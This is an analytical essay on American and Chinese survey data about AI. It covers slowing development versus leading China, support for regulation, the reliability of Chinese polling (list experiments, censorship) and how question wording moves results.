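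Age also limits what RAND's finding can explain. Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to say they use and understand AI (CBS News, 2026), and Balara reports that voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use it monthly, yet younger Americans care least about leading. This doesn't contradict RAND, which compared people of similar age, but it means that whatever makes older Americans want to lead has a much larger effect than familiarity does. Wider use of AI is also no reason to expect support for leadership to grow. Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more but their opinion of it had worsened.

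### Slower than now, faster than China

In the September 2026 CBS News poll, most adults wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China. CBS attributes the reluctance to stop AI altogether to this perceived need to compete and to hopes for medical and scientific discoveries.

A person can consistently want AI development to slow down and want the United States to develop AI faster than China, because the first is relative to today's pace and the second to China's. They may think American companies could slow down and still move faster than China, expect China to slow down as well, or believe that safety work takes little time.

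Many respondents may also have agreed with each statement without comparing them. The United States would need a comfortable lead to slow down and still stay ahead, and few Americans are confident of one. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Some people who want to slow down and stay ahead may therefore not expect to get both.

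### How many people want both

CBS describes its majorities in words, but other polls give enough numbers to work out a range for how many respondents hold both wishes. If a% of respondents give one answer and b% give another in the same survey, the share who give both is at least (a + b − 100)% and at most the smaller of a% and b%.

In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules and 79% wanted an American lead, so between 59% and 79% wanted both. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 63%.

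Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll gives a similar result. In it, 69% of Americans called competition with China important and 86% supported independent safety standards, so at least 55% must have done both. And 77% wanted to slow AI down or stop until developers can evaluate its safety, so at least 46% must have wanted this while also calling competition with China important.

The polls in favour of caution and the polls in favour of leadership therefore don't contradict each other, and both sides of the debate are mostly quoting the same people. The number of people who want both depends on how strongly they must care about leading. Combining the 43% in Pew's survey who called leadership extremely or very important with Gallup's 80% guarantees an overlap of only about 23%, a rough figure because it mixes two surveys.

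RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) describes a 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. Between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, and between 77% and 84% agreed that preventing harm is better than reacting to it. Many must have agreed with both, but more people found the argument for prevention convincing.

### What the "lead, but carefully" majority would approve

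The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which policies these people support. If 86% of adults support a policy, then even if the other 14% all belonged to the 59% who want both leadership and safety rules, 45 of those 59 percentage points, or 76% of the group, would still support it. Support from just over 70% of all adults is enough to guarantee a majority of the group. The table gives these minimums for several positions. They assume that the different polls describe the same public, which is only approximately true, and the real shares are probably higher.

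| Position | Source | Share of all respondents | Minimum share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards, even if slower | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 86% | 76% |
| Have the government certify AI systems | RCR Wireless, 2025 | 79% | 64% |
| Let the government audit AI already in use | RCR Wireless, 2025 | 78% | 63% |
| Slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | El Balad, 2026 | 77% | 61% |
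| Oppose a new data centre in one's own community | Claims Journal, 2026 | 72% | 53% |
| Outlaw exports of powerful models to adversaries | TIME, 2024 | 63% | 37% |

People don't regard certification, for example, as a threat to American leadership. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported it, although Republicans care much more about leading. If Republicans thought certification would let China take the lead, their support would probably have been noticeably lower.

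An export ban is an obvious choice for people who want the US both to lead and to be careful, since it keeps powerful AI away from rivals without speeding anything up at home. The lowest possible support for a ban within this group is below half, but only 14% of voters in TIME's 2024 poll opposed one, so at most a quarter of the group could be against it. Among Republicans, 73% were in favour. Axios reports that 62% of respondents in a November 2024 poll supported banning exports of AI products to hostile countries.

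Most Americans also want the United States to develop AI with allies. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14% wanted it to work independently. Even among Republicans, 19% chose independence.

The group would probably resist some of what a race requires. Trump opposes slowing the construction of data centres because he thinks this would endanger the American lead, but most Americans oppose having one nearby. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) puts opposition at 85% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 55% among Republicans. People who refuse a data centre in their own town may be happy for another town to have it, so these answers don't amount to opposition to data centres in general, but companies still have to build them somewhere.

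Everyone in the group chose safety rules over developing AI as fast as possible, but they may hold that view less firmly if they come to believe the rules would let China win. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation, 33% said strict rules, and 23% were unsure. That 10-point lead for caution is much smaller than the 71-point gap in Gallup's survey.

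In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling effort, also found that a third of respondents (33%) preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The project calls this a 14% increase over their first answers, which probably means 14 percentage points, up from 19%.

Support for racing on AI even if it means less safety work seems to reach about a third of Americans when pollsters stress the threat from China. It is higher among Trump's voters, though even they are divided. The Blaze reports that 44% of right-leaning respondents in Politico's September poll wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 40% wanted it to continue, a difference that could be due to chance. Among left-leaning respondents, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue.

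## What Chinese surveys find and how far they can be trusted

Gallup asked Americans whether they would keep AI safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Nobody seems to have asked Chinese adults the same question. Pollsters in China have asked whether AI does more good than harm, whether the government should regulate it and how threatening the United States is, and a few have asked about a pause in AI development. But in published surveys, they do not appear to have asked about caution that would mean losing ground to the United States, so any comparison between the two publics relies on answers to different questions.

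### How Chinese respondents see AI

The best-known survey finding about China is enthusiasm for AI. *AI Monitor 2026*, an international poll by the French market research company Ipsos, found that 83% of respondents in China were excited about AI, more than in Indonesia (76%) or South Korea (74%). *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay on Chinese attitudes to new technology, cites polling in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, and 88% intentionally used it, compared with 48% of Americans.

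The 85% figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025, so two of the most quoted figures on Chinese optimism probably come from one company. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos may not include these data in its own published reports, which makes them harder to check.

Excitement about AI also coexists with distrust. Ipsos found that 79% of respondents in China use AI tools even though they do not always trust them, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared.

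The most detailed evidence about AI risk comes from students. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. They recruited through Treehole, an online platform at each university open only to current students, and paid each respondent a small random sum through the messaging app WeChat.

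Of these students, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.49% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women (83% versus 76%). Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. When Corvino and Li asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

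That ranking is less distinctively Chinese than it looks, because American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. The students rated the risk of extinction lower than Americans did in a YouGov poll, where 44% called it very or somewhat likely. But that comparison is loose, because Corvino and Li print a question about worry and report the answers as agreement.

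Most of the students (85.3%) said the government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. When Corvino and Li asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7% disagreed and 25.68% agreed. The summary at the top of their article misprints these two majorities as 31% and 7%, although it describes both results correctly in words.

People's tendency to agree with a pollster's statement can't explain the cooperation result. Agreeing meant saying that cooperation was unnecessary, so the tendency would have lowered the 60.7% who disagreed. But a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed, and someone can think cooperation is necessary without wanting China to give anything up for it.

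### How Chinese respondents see the United States

Foreign policy surveys rarely mention AI, but they measure how people feel about leading and about losing to a rival. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues) reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025. NORC, the organisation behind the AP-NORC polls, conducted it for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and the Carter Center, a nonprofit founded by former president Jimmy Carter.

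In this survey, 48% wanted China to share leadership in the world, 41% wanted it to play the dominant role and 11% wanted it to have no leadership role. The overall margin of error was 4.12 points, but the margin for the gap between the top two answers was about 7.8 points, because each person who switches from one to the other moves both figures. The seven-point lead for sharing could therefore be due to chance.

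When asked what makes China influential, 76% of respondents called technology and innovation very important, close to the share for military strength (79%) and slightly above that for economic power (73%). *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Broomby, 2025) reports that 55% called economic competition with the United States a major threat and 57% said the same of a possible conflict over Taiwan, the two most feared threats in the survey. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) adds that only 17% regarded the United States as a friend, but 61% wanted China to pursue friendly cooperation with it at times and limit its power at others.

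One question in the survey did include a tradeoff. Smeltz and colleagues asked whether China should be more willing to decide global problems within the United Nations even if it sometimes had to compromise on its preferred policies, and 77% agreed. This is as close as Chinese foreign-policy polling comes to asking about a binding agreement on AI. The compromises were vague, though, and China holds a veto in the Security Council, so respondents may have expected to make them rarely.

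For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University surveyed 2,000 adults in mainland China online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated 17 threats to China, including AI and the United States, from one (very low) to five (very high). The averages relevant to AI are below, with nuclear war for comparison.

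| Threat to China | Average score | Rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 1 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 3 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI | 2.86 | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 16 |

Roughly six in ten respondents rated competition with the United States a high or very high threat, and about three in ten rated uncontrolled AI that way. These shares are approximate because the ones CISS reports for each threat add up to about 103%. The averages are more reliable, and they show that respondents worried more about competition with the United States than about uncontrolled AI, but did not dismiss the risk of uncontrolled AI.

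CISS also found that 79% of respondents thought American strategy aims to contain China's development. But when asked what matters most in relations between the two countries, 52% chose economic and trade interests and only 8% chose technological competition. This suggests that most Chinese people don't see the rivalry mainly as a technology race.

For a newer survey that also covers rivalry, researchers questioned 2,506 mainland adults between late October 2025 and early January 2026, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). They plan to poll twice a year, so if they added a question about AI, they could track answers over time.

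### Pausing AI, and safety against innovation

Corvino and Li asked their students whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in the development of large-scale AI systems. The students opposed it by 43% to 35%, with 21% neutral or uncertain. In 2023, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause in a YouGov poll, depending on the wording, and 51% did in a Rethink Priorities survey.

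A worldwide pause would also bind American companies, so students who opposed it were not necessarily afraid of falling behind them. The simplest explanation is that these students expected AI to be good for society and saw no reason to delay it, though some may have doubted that American companies would comply.

The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, also asked about a pause, and Corvino and Li quote its results. In an all-Chinese sample, 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models. If these were two options in one question, about 33% wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. In the same poll, 91% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models in social services, so support for rules was much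 higher than support for a pause, as it is in the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to having people choose between speed and safety. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata ran the same experiment in seven countries, including 2,036 adults in China and 2,012 in the United States. Quotas kept each sample close to the national mix of age, gender and education.

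The study used a conjoint experiment. Respondents chose which of two imaginary proposals they preferred for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. By varying these features over many choices, the researchers could estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

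Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. Respondents who didn't care about the objective would have chosen each half of the time. The gap understates the preference for safety. If the features varied independently, both proposals had the same objective in half of the pairs, so the objective could not affect those choices. In the other half, where respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, about 62% must have picked safety.

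Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but too weakly for the result to be statistically significant (p = 0.072). If the Chinese public were exactly indifferent, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The Chinese and American samples were about the same size, so the weaker Chinese result mostly reflects a smaller gap. Americans were among the three publics that preferred safety most strongly.

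Chinese adults therefore either lean slightly towards safety or are about evenly divided. Neither result fits a public eager to sacrifice safety for speed. But the experiment did not mention a rival, and promoting innovation is not quite the same as speeding up AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Chinese respondents, like Americans, preferred government authority to company authority. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between them.

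### An optimistic public or a regulating one

These surveys can be read as showing that the Chinese public backs rapid development. Large majorities expect AI to do good, few fear extinction, and the students opposed a pause even if every country joined it. People also have a patriotic reason to want progress. Asterisk reports that Chinese leaders have repeated the slogan "those who fall behind get beaten" since 1956, and that every pupil learns how the last imperial dynasty missed the industrial revolution and was defeated by foreign powers. Someone who accepts that lesson and thinks Washington wants to contain China has good reason to want China to develop AI quickly.

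The same surveys could also mean that people are relaxed about AI because they expect the state to control it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Most students thought that safe AI requires cooperation with the Americans, and most adults in the Chicago Council survey would let China compromise within the United Nations. On this reading, Chinese optimism about AI does not amount to support for racing, because nobody has told respondents about the possible harms of racing.

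These readings overlap a good deal, much as many Americans want both leadership and safety rules. They differ on whether people would accept a delay for safety. The pause questions provide evidence against this, while the conjoint experiment slightly supports it. The readings also differ on international cooperation, which the students considered necessary, although adults in the conjoint experiment preferred national regulation to international regulation.

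The cooperation results may not conflict, because people can want Beijing and Washington to cooperate and still want each government to write its own rules. The surveys also sampled different groups. In the Chicago Council survey, people with a college degree preferred shared leadership to dominance by 57% to 35%, a much larger gap than in the whole population. Students at the two most selective universities probably favor shared leadership even more.

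### What an optimistic answer means

Asterisk argues that Chinese enthusiasm for AI in these surveys could be partly fear. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs, and the official message was that those who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the feeling that whoever misses an opportunity will be left out for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent installed on their phones.

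Someone with that outlook could easily say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and mean that ignoring it would be foolish. They could also say that they trust AI and mean that they are confident it will matter. Asterisk concludes that most of these survey questions cannot separate excitement about AI from the belief that it is inevitable.

The Ipsos figures offer some support for this. They show that 83% are excited and 79% use tools they do not always trust. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% must be in both groups. That overlap seems to fit people who feel they must keep up better than it fits uncritical fans, but it doesn't prove that they are afraid, since plenty of people happily use tools they don't fully trust.

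This ambiguity weakens the case for racing more than the case for caution. People who adopt AI because they fear being left behind might be relieved if everyone slowed down, or might want China to move faster so that more people can benefit. The existing survey questions do not distinguish between these views.

### Who answers

Online panels in China reach people who use the internet often and are willing to fill in questionnaires. In the method notes to its global polls, Ipsos has for years described its Chinese respondents as more urban, more educated and better off than the population as a whole. Quotas and weighting correct only for the traits they include.

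The likely effect of having too many well-off graduates in an online panel depends on the question. Across all seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others. In the Chicago Council survey, educated Chinese were more in favor of sharing leadership. If both patterns hold in China, such a panel would make the public look less cautious about AI and less nationalistic than it is.

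The student sample is an extreme case, and Corvino and Li say that their results do not apply to the wider population. Some other comparisons rest on very few people. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, reports that every Chinese respondent gave the highest possible risk rating to the misuse of AI by criminals. Complete agreement is almost impossible in a large sample, so probably only a handful of people rated each statement.

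The Chicago Council survey has the best sample because it drew mobile numbers at random from all four national networks, and interviewers could switch to several major dialects. But few people took part. The 91,806 numbers yielded 1,002 interviews, about one for every 92, though callers may not have tried them all. People who dislike discussing foreign policy with a stranger on the phone presumably hang up, and in China some of them have political reasons to be careful.

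| Survey | When | Who answered and how | Asked about AI? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students at two universities, online | Yes, in detail | Elite students, whose WeChat IDs the researchers collected |
| Smeltz and colleagues | April to June 2025 | 1,002 adults, random mobile numbers, live interviewers | No | Few people take part |
| CISS | July and September 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | Only as a threat to China | Figures that do not add up to 100% |
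| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 2,036 adults, recruited by Dynata to quotas | Yes, safety or innovation | Names no rival |
| Ipsos | 2026 | Online panel in an international poll | Yes, feelings and use | Well-off, urban respondents |

### What pollsters can ask and what people hear

Foreign organisations must hire a licensed Chinese firm to poll the Chinese public, and surveys on social questions need official approval. Smeltz and colleagues asked only about foreign policy to avoid the sensitivities of domestic politics. A question such as "Should the government slow down AI even if the United States takes the lead?" would be difficult to ask under these limits, because answering yes would mean rejecting a national priority. That may be one reason no such survey exists.

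People's answers also depend on what they have been able to read. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value. It reports that the state has censored articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned of declining quality in the creative industries. People who have never seen such arguments can sincerely answer that AI is good.

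Censorship is a different problem from preference falsification, in which people give survey answers they do not believe because their true opinions seem risky or unwelcome to share. Better anonymity can reduce preference falsification but not the effects of censorship, which changes the opinions themselves.

A CISS experiment shows how quickly such opinions can move. CISS gave random groups of respondents news reports about trade between China and the United States, then asked them to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among people who had read no reports, 35 among those who had read negative reports, 50 among those who had read neutral ones, and 48 among those who had read positive ones.

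Some answers have changed by larger amounts from year to year. In CISS's 2024 survey, 42% of respondents blamed mainly third parties for the war between Russia and Ukraine, but in 2025 only 4% did. CISS added middle options to some questions in 2025 and adjusted the older results, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a 38-point change in one year is more consistent with respondents following official cues than with their holding settled convictions. Opinion about AI might shift as easily if the official message changed.

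### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without anyone having to admit it. Suppose researchers with 2,000 respondents want to know how many people support the national leadership.

The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups of 1,000. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea most days", "I have travelled abroad" and "I enjoy football". Each person reports only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

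The treatment group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the national leadership". Again, each person says only how many they agree with. Someone who answers "two" might support the leadership or might just like tea and football.

Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and any difference between their averages must come from the fourth statement. If the control group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.1, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% of respondents support the leadership.

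The researchers then compare this with a direct question. If 90% openly say they support the leadership, the 30-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

The list method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise. Answers to the list vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to politics, and with a typical spread (a standard deviation of one), the margin of error for the 60% is about nine points. It would be about two points for a direct question with 90% agreement in a group of 1,000. The protection is also incomplete, because a person in the treatment group who answers "zero" reveals that they do not support the leadership. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will reject all of them.

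Critics point out that people may count less carefully when a list is longer. If the treatment group undercounted by 0.1 on average, the estimate would drop from 60% to 50%, and the researchers would mistake careless counting for fear. They can test for this by adding a harmless fourth statement that a known share of people would count, and checking whether the method recovers that share.

### What list experiments found in China

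Two published studies have used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese leadership. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) reports four such experiments from an online survey. On each of the four measures, support was 24.5 to 26.5 points higher when respondents were asked directly than when it was estimated from the lists. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Several of these groups are common on the online panels that pollsters use for questions about AI.

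In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly. Support was between 50% and 70% in list experiments, which are designed to hide each person's answer. The researchers treat even this range as an upper limit, because some respondents may not trust the list to hide their views.

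Two teams found a gap of at least 20 points, so careless counting is unlikely to explain all of it. Most people still supported the leadership in the list experiments, so the studies do not show that Chinese opinion is the opposite of what people say.

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment about AI in China. If, as a stress test, we subtract 25 points from each answer that matches official policy, the students' support for government regulation would fall from 85% to 60%, and the share who expect AI to do more good than harm would fall from 80% to 55%. Both would still be majorities, but the share who think that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States would fall from 61% to 36%.

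### Whether AI is sensitive enough

A correction of 25 points is probably too large for most questions about AI, because saying that chatbots make mistakes is much safer than saying that one does not support the Party. In the Ipsos poll, nearly four in five Chinese respondents said they do not always trust AI tools. The students opposed a pause overall, but 35% supported one, even though the leadership treats AI as central to its economic plans. When Corvino and Li asked which risk of AI concerned them most, the students most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy. That is an awkward answer in a country whose government runs extensive camera networks, and the students gave it even though the researchers had their WeChat IDs.

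The student majorities in favor of regulation and cooperation are harder to judge because, as Corvino and Li acknowledge, both views match the official position. If anything, that position has become clearer since. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against developing superhuman AI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global governance framework based on consensus. A Chinese respondent who favors caution or an international agreement therefore risks little by saying so.

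American polling offers a rough check on the Chinese figures for regulation. In a 2022 poll, 82% of Americans, who had no reason to fear the government, supported regulating AI, so 85% support among Chinese students is not suspicious by comparison. But no one seems to have asked the students whether the government should regulate other things, such as bicycles. If 85% would agree to that too, their support for regulating AI is weak evidence of what they think about AI in particular.

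Chinese respondents also depart from official positions on rivalry. Beijing says it will never seek hegemony, yet 41% of the Chicago Council's respondents wanted China to play the dominant role in the world. The adults in the conjoint experiment preferred national regulation of AI, although Xi calls for global governance. The conjoint format may have made it easier to express such preferences, because someone who picks between proposals that differ in several ways does not reveal which difference decided the choice.

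The risk of preference falsification is probably greatest on questions about the state itself, such as whether people trust the government to control AI, so Edelman's very high figures for Chinese trust should be read with more caution than the Ipsos figures on excitement. The risk is also high on questions about a unilateral slowdown, because someone who accepts that China might fall behind the United States could look unpatriotic to an interviewer, friends or an official. If pollsters ever ask about a unilateral slowdown directly, they should expect some supporters to hide their views, and a list experiment would be the right way to check.

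### Whether the two countries use the same scale

People in different countries can use the same answer options differently. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, some avoid the ends of a scale, and others choose the middle when they don't want to commit. If one of these habits is more common in China than in the United States, part of the gap between the two countries' survey results reflects that habit rather than different opinions about AI.

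People who tend to agree with any survey statement would say they are both excited and nervous about AI. In India, 79% told Ipsos they were excited and 63% said they were nervous, so at least 42% said both. Thailand had a similar pattern. Ipsos describes both countries as just as positive as China but much more nervous, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain Chinese enthusiasm.

Forced-choice questions avoid this problem better, because respondents pick one of two proposals instead of rating them on a scale. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment used forced choices, and Americans still preferred safety more strongly than Chinese respondents did. So the difference between the countries is real, though the optimism figures of 85% and 45% may exaggerate it.

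On the one question asked with the same wording in both countries, about the same share of Chinese students and American adults were worried about AI. Corvino and Li copied the question, about worry in daily life, from a Rethink Priorities survey of American adults. Among the students, 31% were worried, compared with at most 28% of the Americans. The Chinese look more anxious if we compare only the shares who worried little or not at all, which were 49% of the students and 72% of the Americans, but that leaves out the 20% of students who chose the middle option, neutral or uncertain. The samples also differ, since the Chinese survey covered elite students in 2024 and the American one a general population in 2023.

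## Whether the American majorities survive other wordings, arguments and samples

American pollsters have asked about AI often enough to test whether a majority lasts when the wording, arguments or sample changes, which is not yet possible in China. If a small change in the question can produce a different majority, then polls showing support for caution and polls showing support for leadership are both weak evidence of what people want, and the cue-following view becomes more plausible relative to its two rivals.

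### Opinions made up on the spot

The theory behind the cue-following view is much older than AI polling. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse studied people who had answered the same questions in several interviews over four years. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered only because an interviewer wanted an answer. He also found that, outside a small group who followed politics closely, a person's view on one issue did little to predict their view on a related one.

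John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) presents a more favorable view of the public. In his account, people pick up arguments from the news and politicians, mostly keep those that suit their existing loyalties, and base their answers to pollsters on whichever arguments come to mind first. The answers are sincere, but they change when a different question or a recent headline brings other arguments to mind.

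People seem likely to behave this way on AI. In July 2026, Puck (2026) found that 4% of voters named AI as one of the two most important issues facing the country, half as many as named crime. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in the same month that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. These adults either dislike both parties' positions or don't know what they are. Stanford HAI reported that 41% of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure.

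Some answers have also moved a lot over time. Napolitan News Service has asked three times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, and the two answers tied at 39% in March 2026. The technology changed over that period, so people may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the swings suggest that public opinion was not settled.

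On this view, respondents favor safety when a pollster mentions safety and favor leadership when a pollster mentions China. Many would then fall in both groups because they agreed with two reasonable-sounding ideas in turn, not because they had thought it through and wanted the country to lead carefully.

But the polls also limit how many people can be guessing. In Gallup's question about keeping safety rules, 9% chose the fastest possible development, and respondents could also say they were unsure. A third of people picking at random among the three answers would choose the fastest development. If more than 27% of respondents had guessed this way, more than 9% would have chosen it, so at least 73% had some reason for their answer. This rules out Converse's bleakest picture for that question but not Zaller's, because people who answer from the top of their heads will mostly lean the same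 way if most of what they have heard about AI is worrying.

### The AI Policy Institute's test of wording

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, includes a section on whether support for oversight depends on how the question is framed. The institute has an interest in the answer, because it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI" (*New Polling*, 2026) and has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI policy.

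For the June survey, the institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from Cint's opt-in panels over two days. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The sample doesn't seem to lean against the president, since 40% of respondents approved of Trump's performance and 57% disapproved, compared with 34% and 64% of all adults in Pew's July figures.

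The AI Policy Institute counts eight questions on federal oversight as framings of the same issue. The table adds a ninth question, about shared standards with other countries, because it is the only one with a reference to China in the argument against oversight.

| Oversight option | Argument against it in the question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, against no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
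| Pre-release safety tests required by law | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Focus on safety review, against a focus on AI opportunity | Help American firms stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Review like that for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review, against voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
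| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, official control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led standards, against company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| National security testing by government experts | Government influence over firms, slower development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared standards with other countries | China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 19% |

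The institute concludes that support for oversight persists across framings, and a majority did favor oversight on every question. But the questions were about different policies, so the range from 59% to 78% does not cleanly measure the effect of wording. For example, a person can want the government to require tests and still want companies to write the standards.

The AI Policy Institute says it also tried different wordings on random parts of the sample, which would be a cleaner test. But its toplines, which give the wording of every question, mark only two as asked of just part of the sample, and both are routine follow-ups about past votes and party leanings. If everyone answered all nine questions in one sitting, some people may have backed the later proposals to be consistent with their earlier answers.

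The institute's headline result, the 78%, is one of its least informative because the question contains no objection to standards. The institute says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but respondents read only that standards would help prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, while "no regulation" would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The 69% is better evidence because respondents first read the case for racing, which was that the government should help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors. Among Republicans, 62% still preferred safety review, and 23% preferred to help the companies.

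One pair of results does look like an effect of wording. Support was 59% for letting government experts test models, which companies already allow, and 71% for making tests compulsory. If respondents had considered only the policies, the milder one should have had at least as much support. The compulsory tests had more support than the first proposal in every group, by 16 points among Democrats, 13 among independents and 7 among Republicans. Perhaps some Democrats and independents disliked the first proposal because the question described it as something the federal government, now under Trump, was already doing, whereas the second was a bill in Congress.

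### When the alternative changes

The biggest swing in the institute's survey comes from a proposed ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The description of the ban was nearly identical in both questions, so at least 42% of voters chose it in the first but not in the second.

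Respondents with stable preferences would produce the same numbers, so the swing doesn't establish that people have no firm views. Someone who likes standards best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation, but standards over the ban. The results fit that ranking, including the 78% for standards against no regulation. The swing does undermine any claim that a given percentage of Americans "want a ban", because an advocate can honestly report 63% and an opponent 21%.

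Opinion on data centres follows the same pattern. When the only alternative was a local data centre without AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose not to allow one. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and job-protection requirements, 38% chose not to allow one and 47% chose to allow it.

Offering a neutral option matters almost as much. In a survey fielded from 17 February to 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In March, Quinnipiac found 65% opposed. If Quinnipiac offered no neutral answer, people who didn't much care had to choose between support and opposition, and most seem to have chosen opposition.

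Arguments against a proposal also reduce support for it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for oversight, but its questions on government testing and review, which gave critics a sentence or two, found only 59% to 71% support. The policies aren't identical, and government reviewers may be less popular than independent ones, but the gap of 18 to 30 points suggests that much of the 89% support comes from people who haven't heard a case against testing.

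### Who Americans think is ahead

Two surveys published in summer 2026 had opposite results on whether Americans think the United States or China leads in AI. Pew Research Center found that 12% thought the United States was more advanced and 36% thought China was. Public First, a British research consultancy, found 51% for the United States and 24% for China, according to Wilkins in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*.

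| | Pew Research Center | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 22–28 June 2026 | 2–25 May 2026 |
| Respondents | 3,488 American adults | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries, Americans among them |
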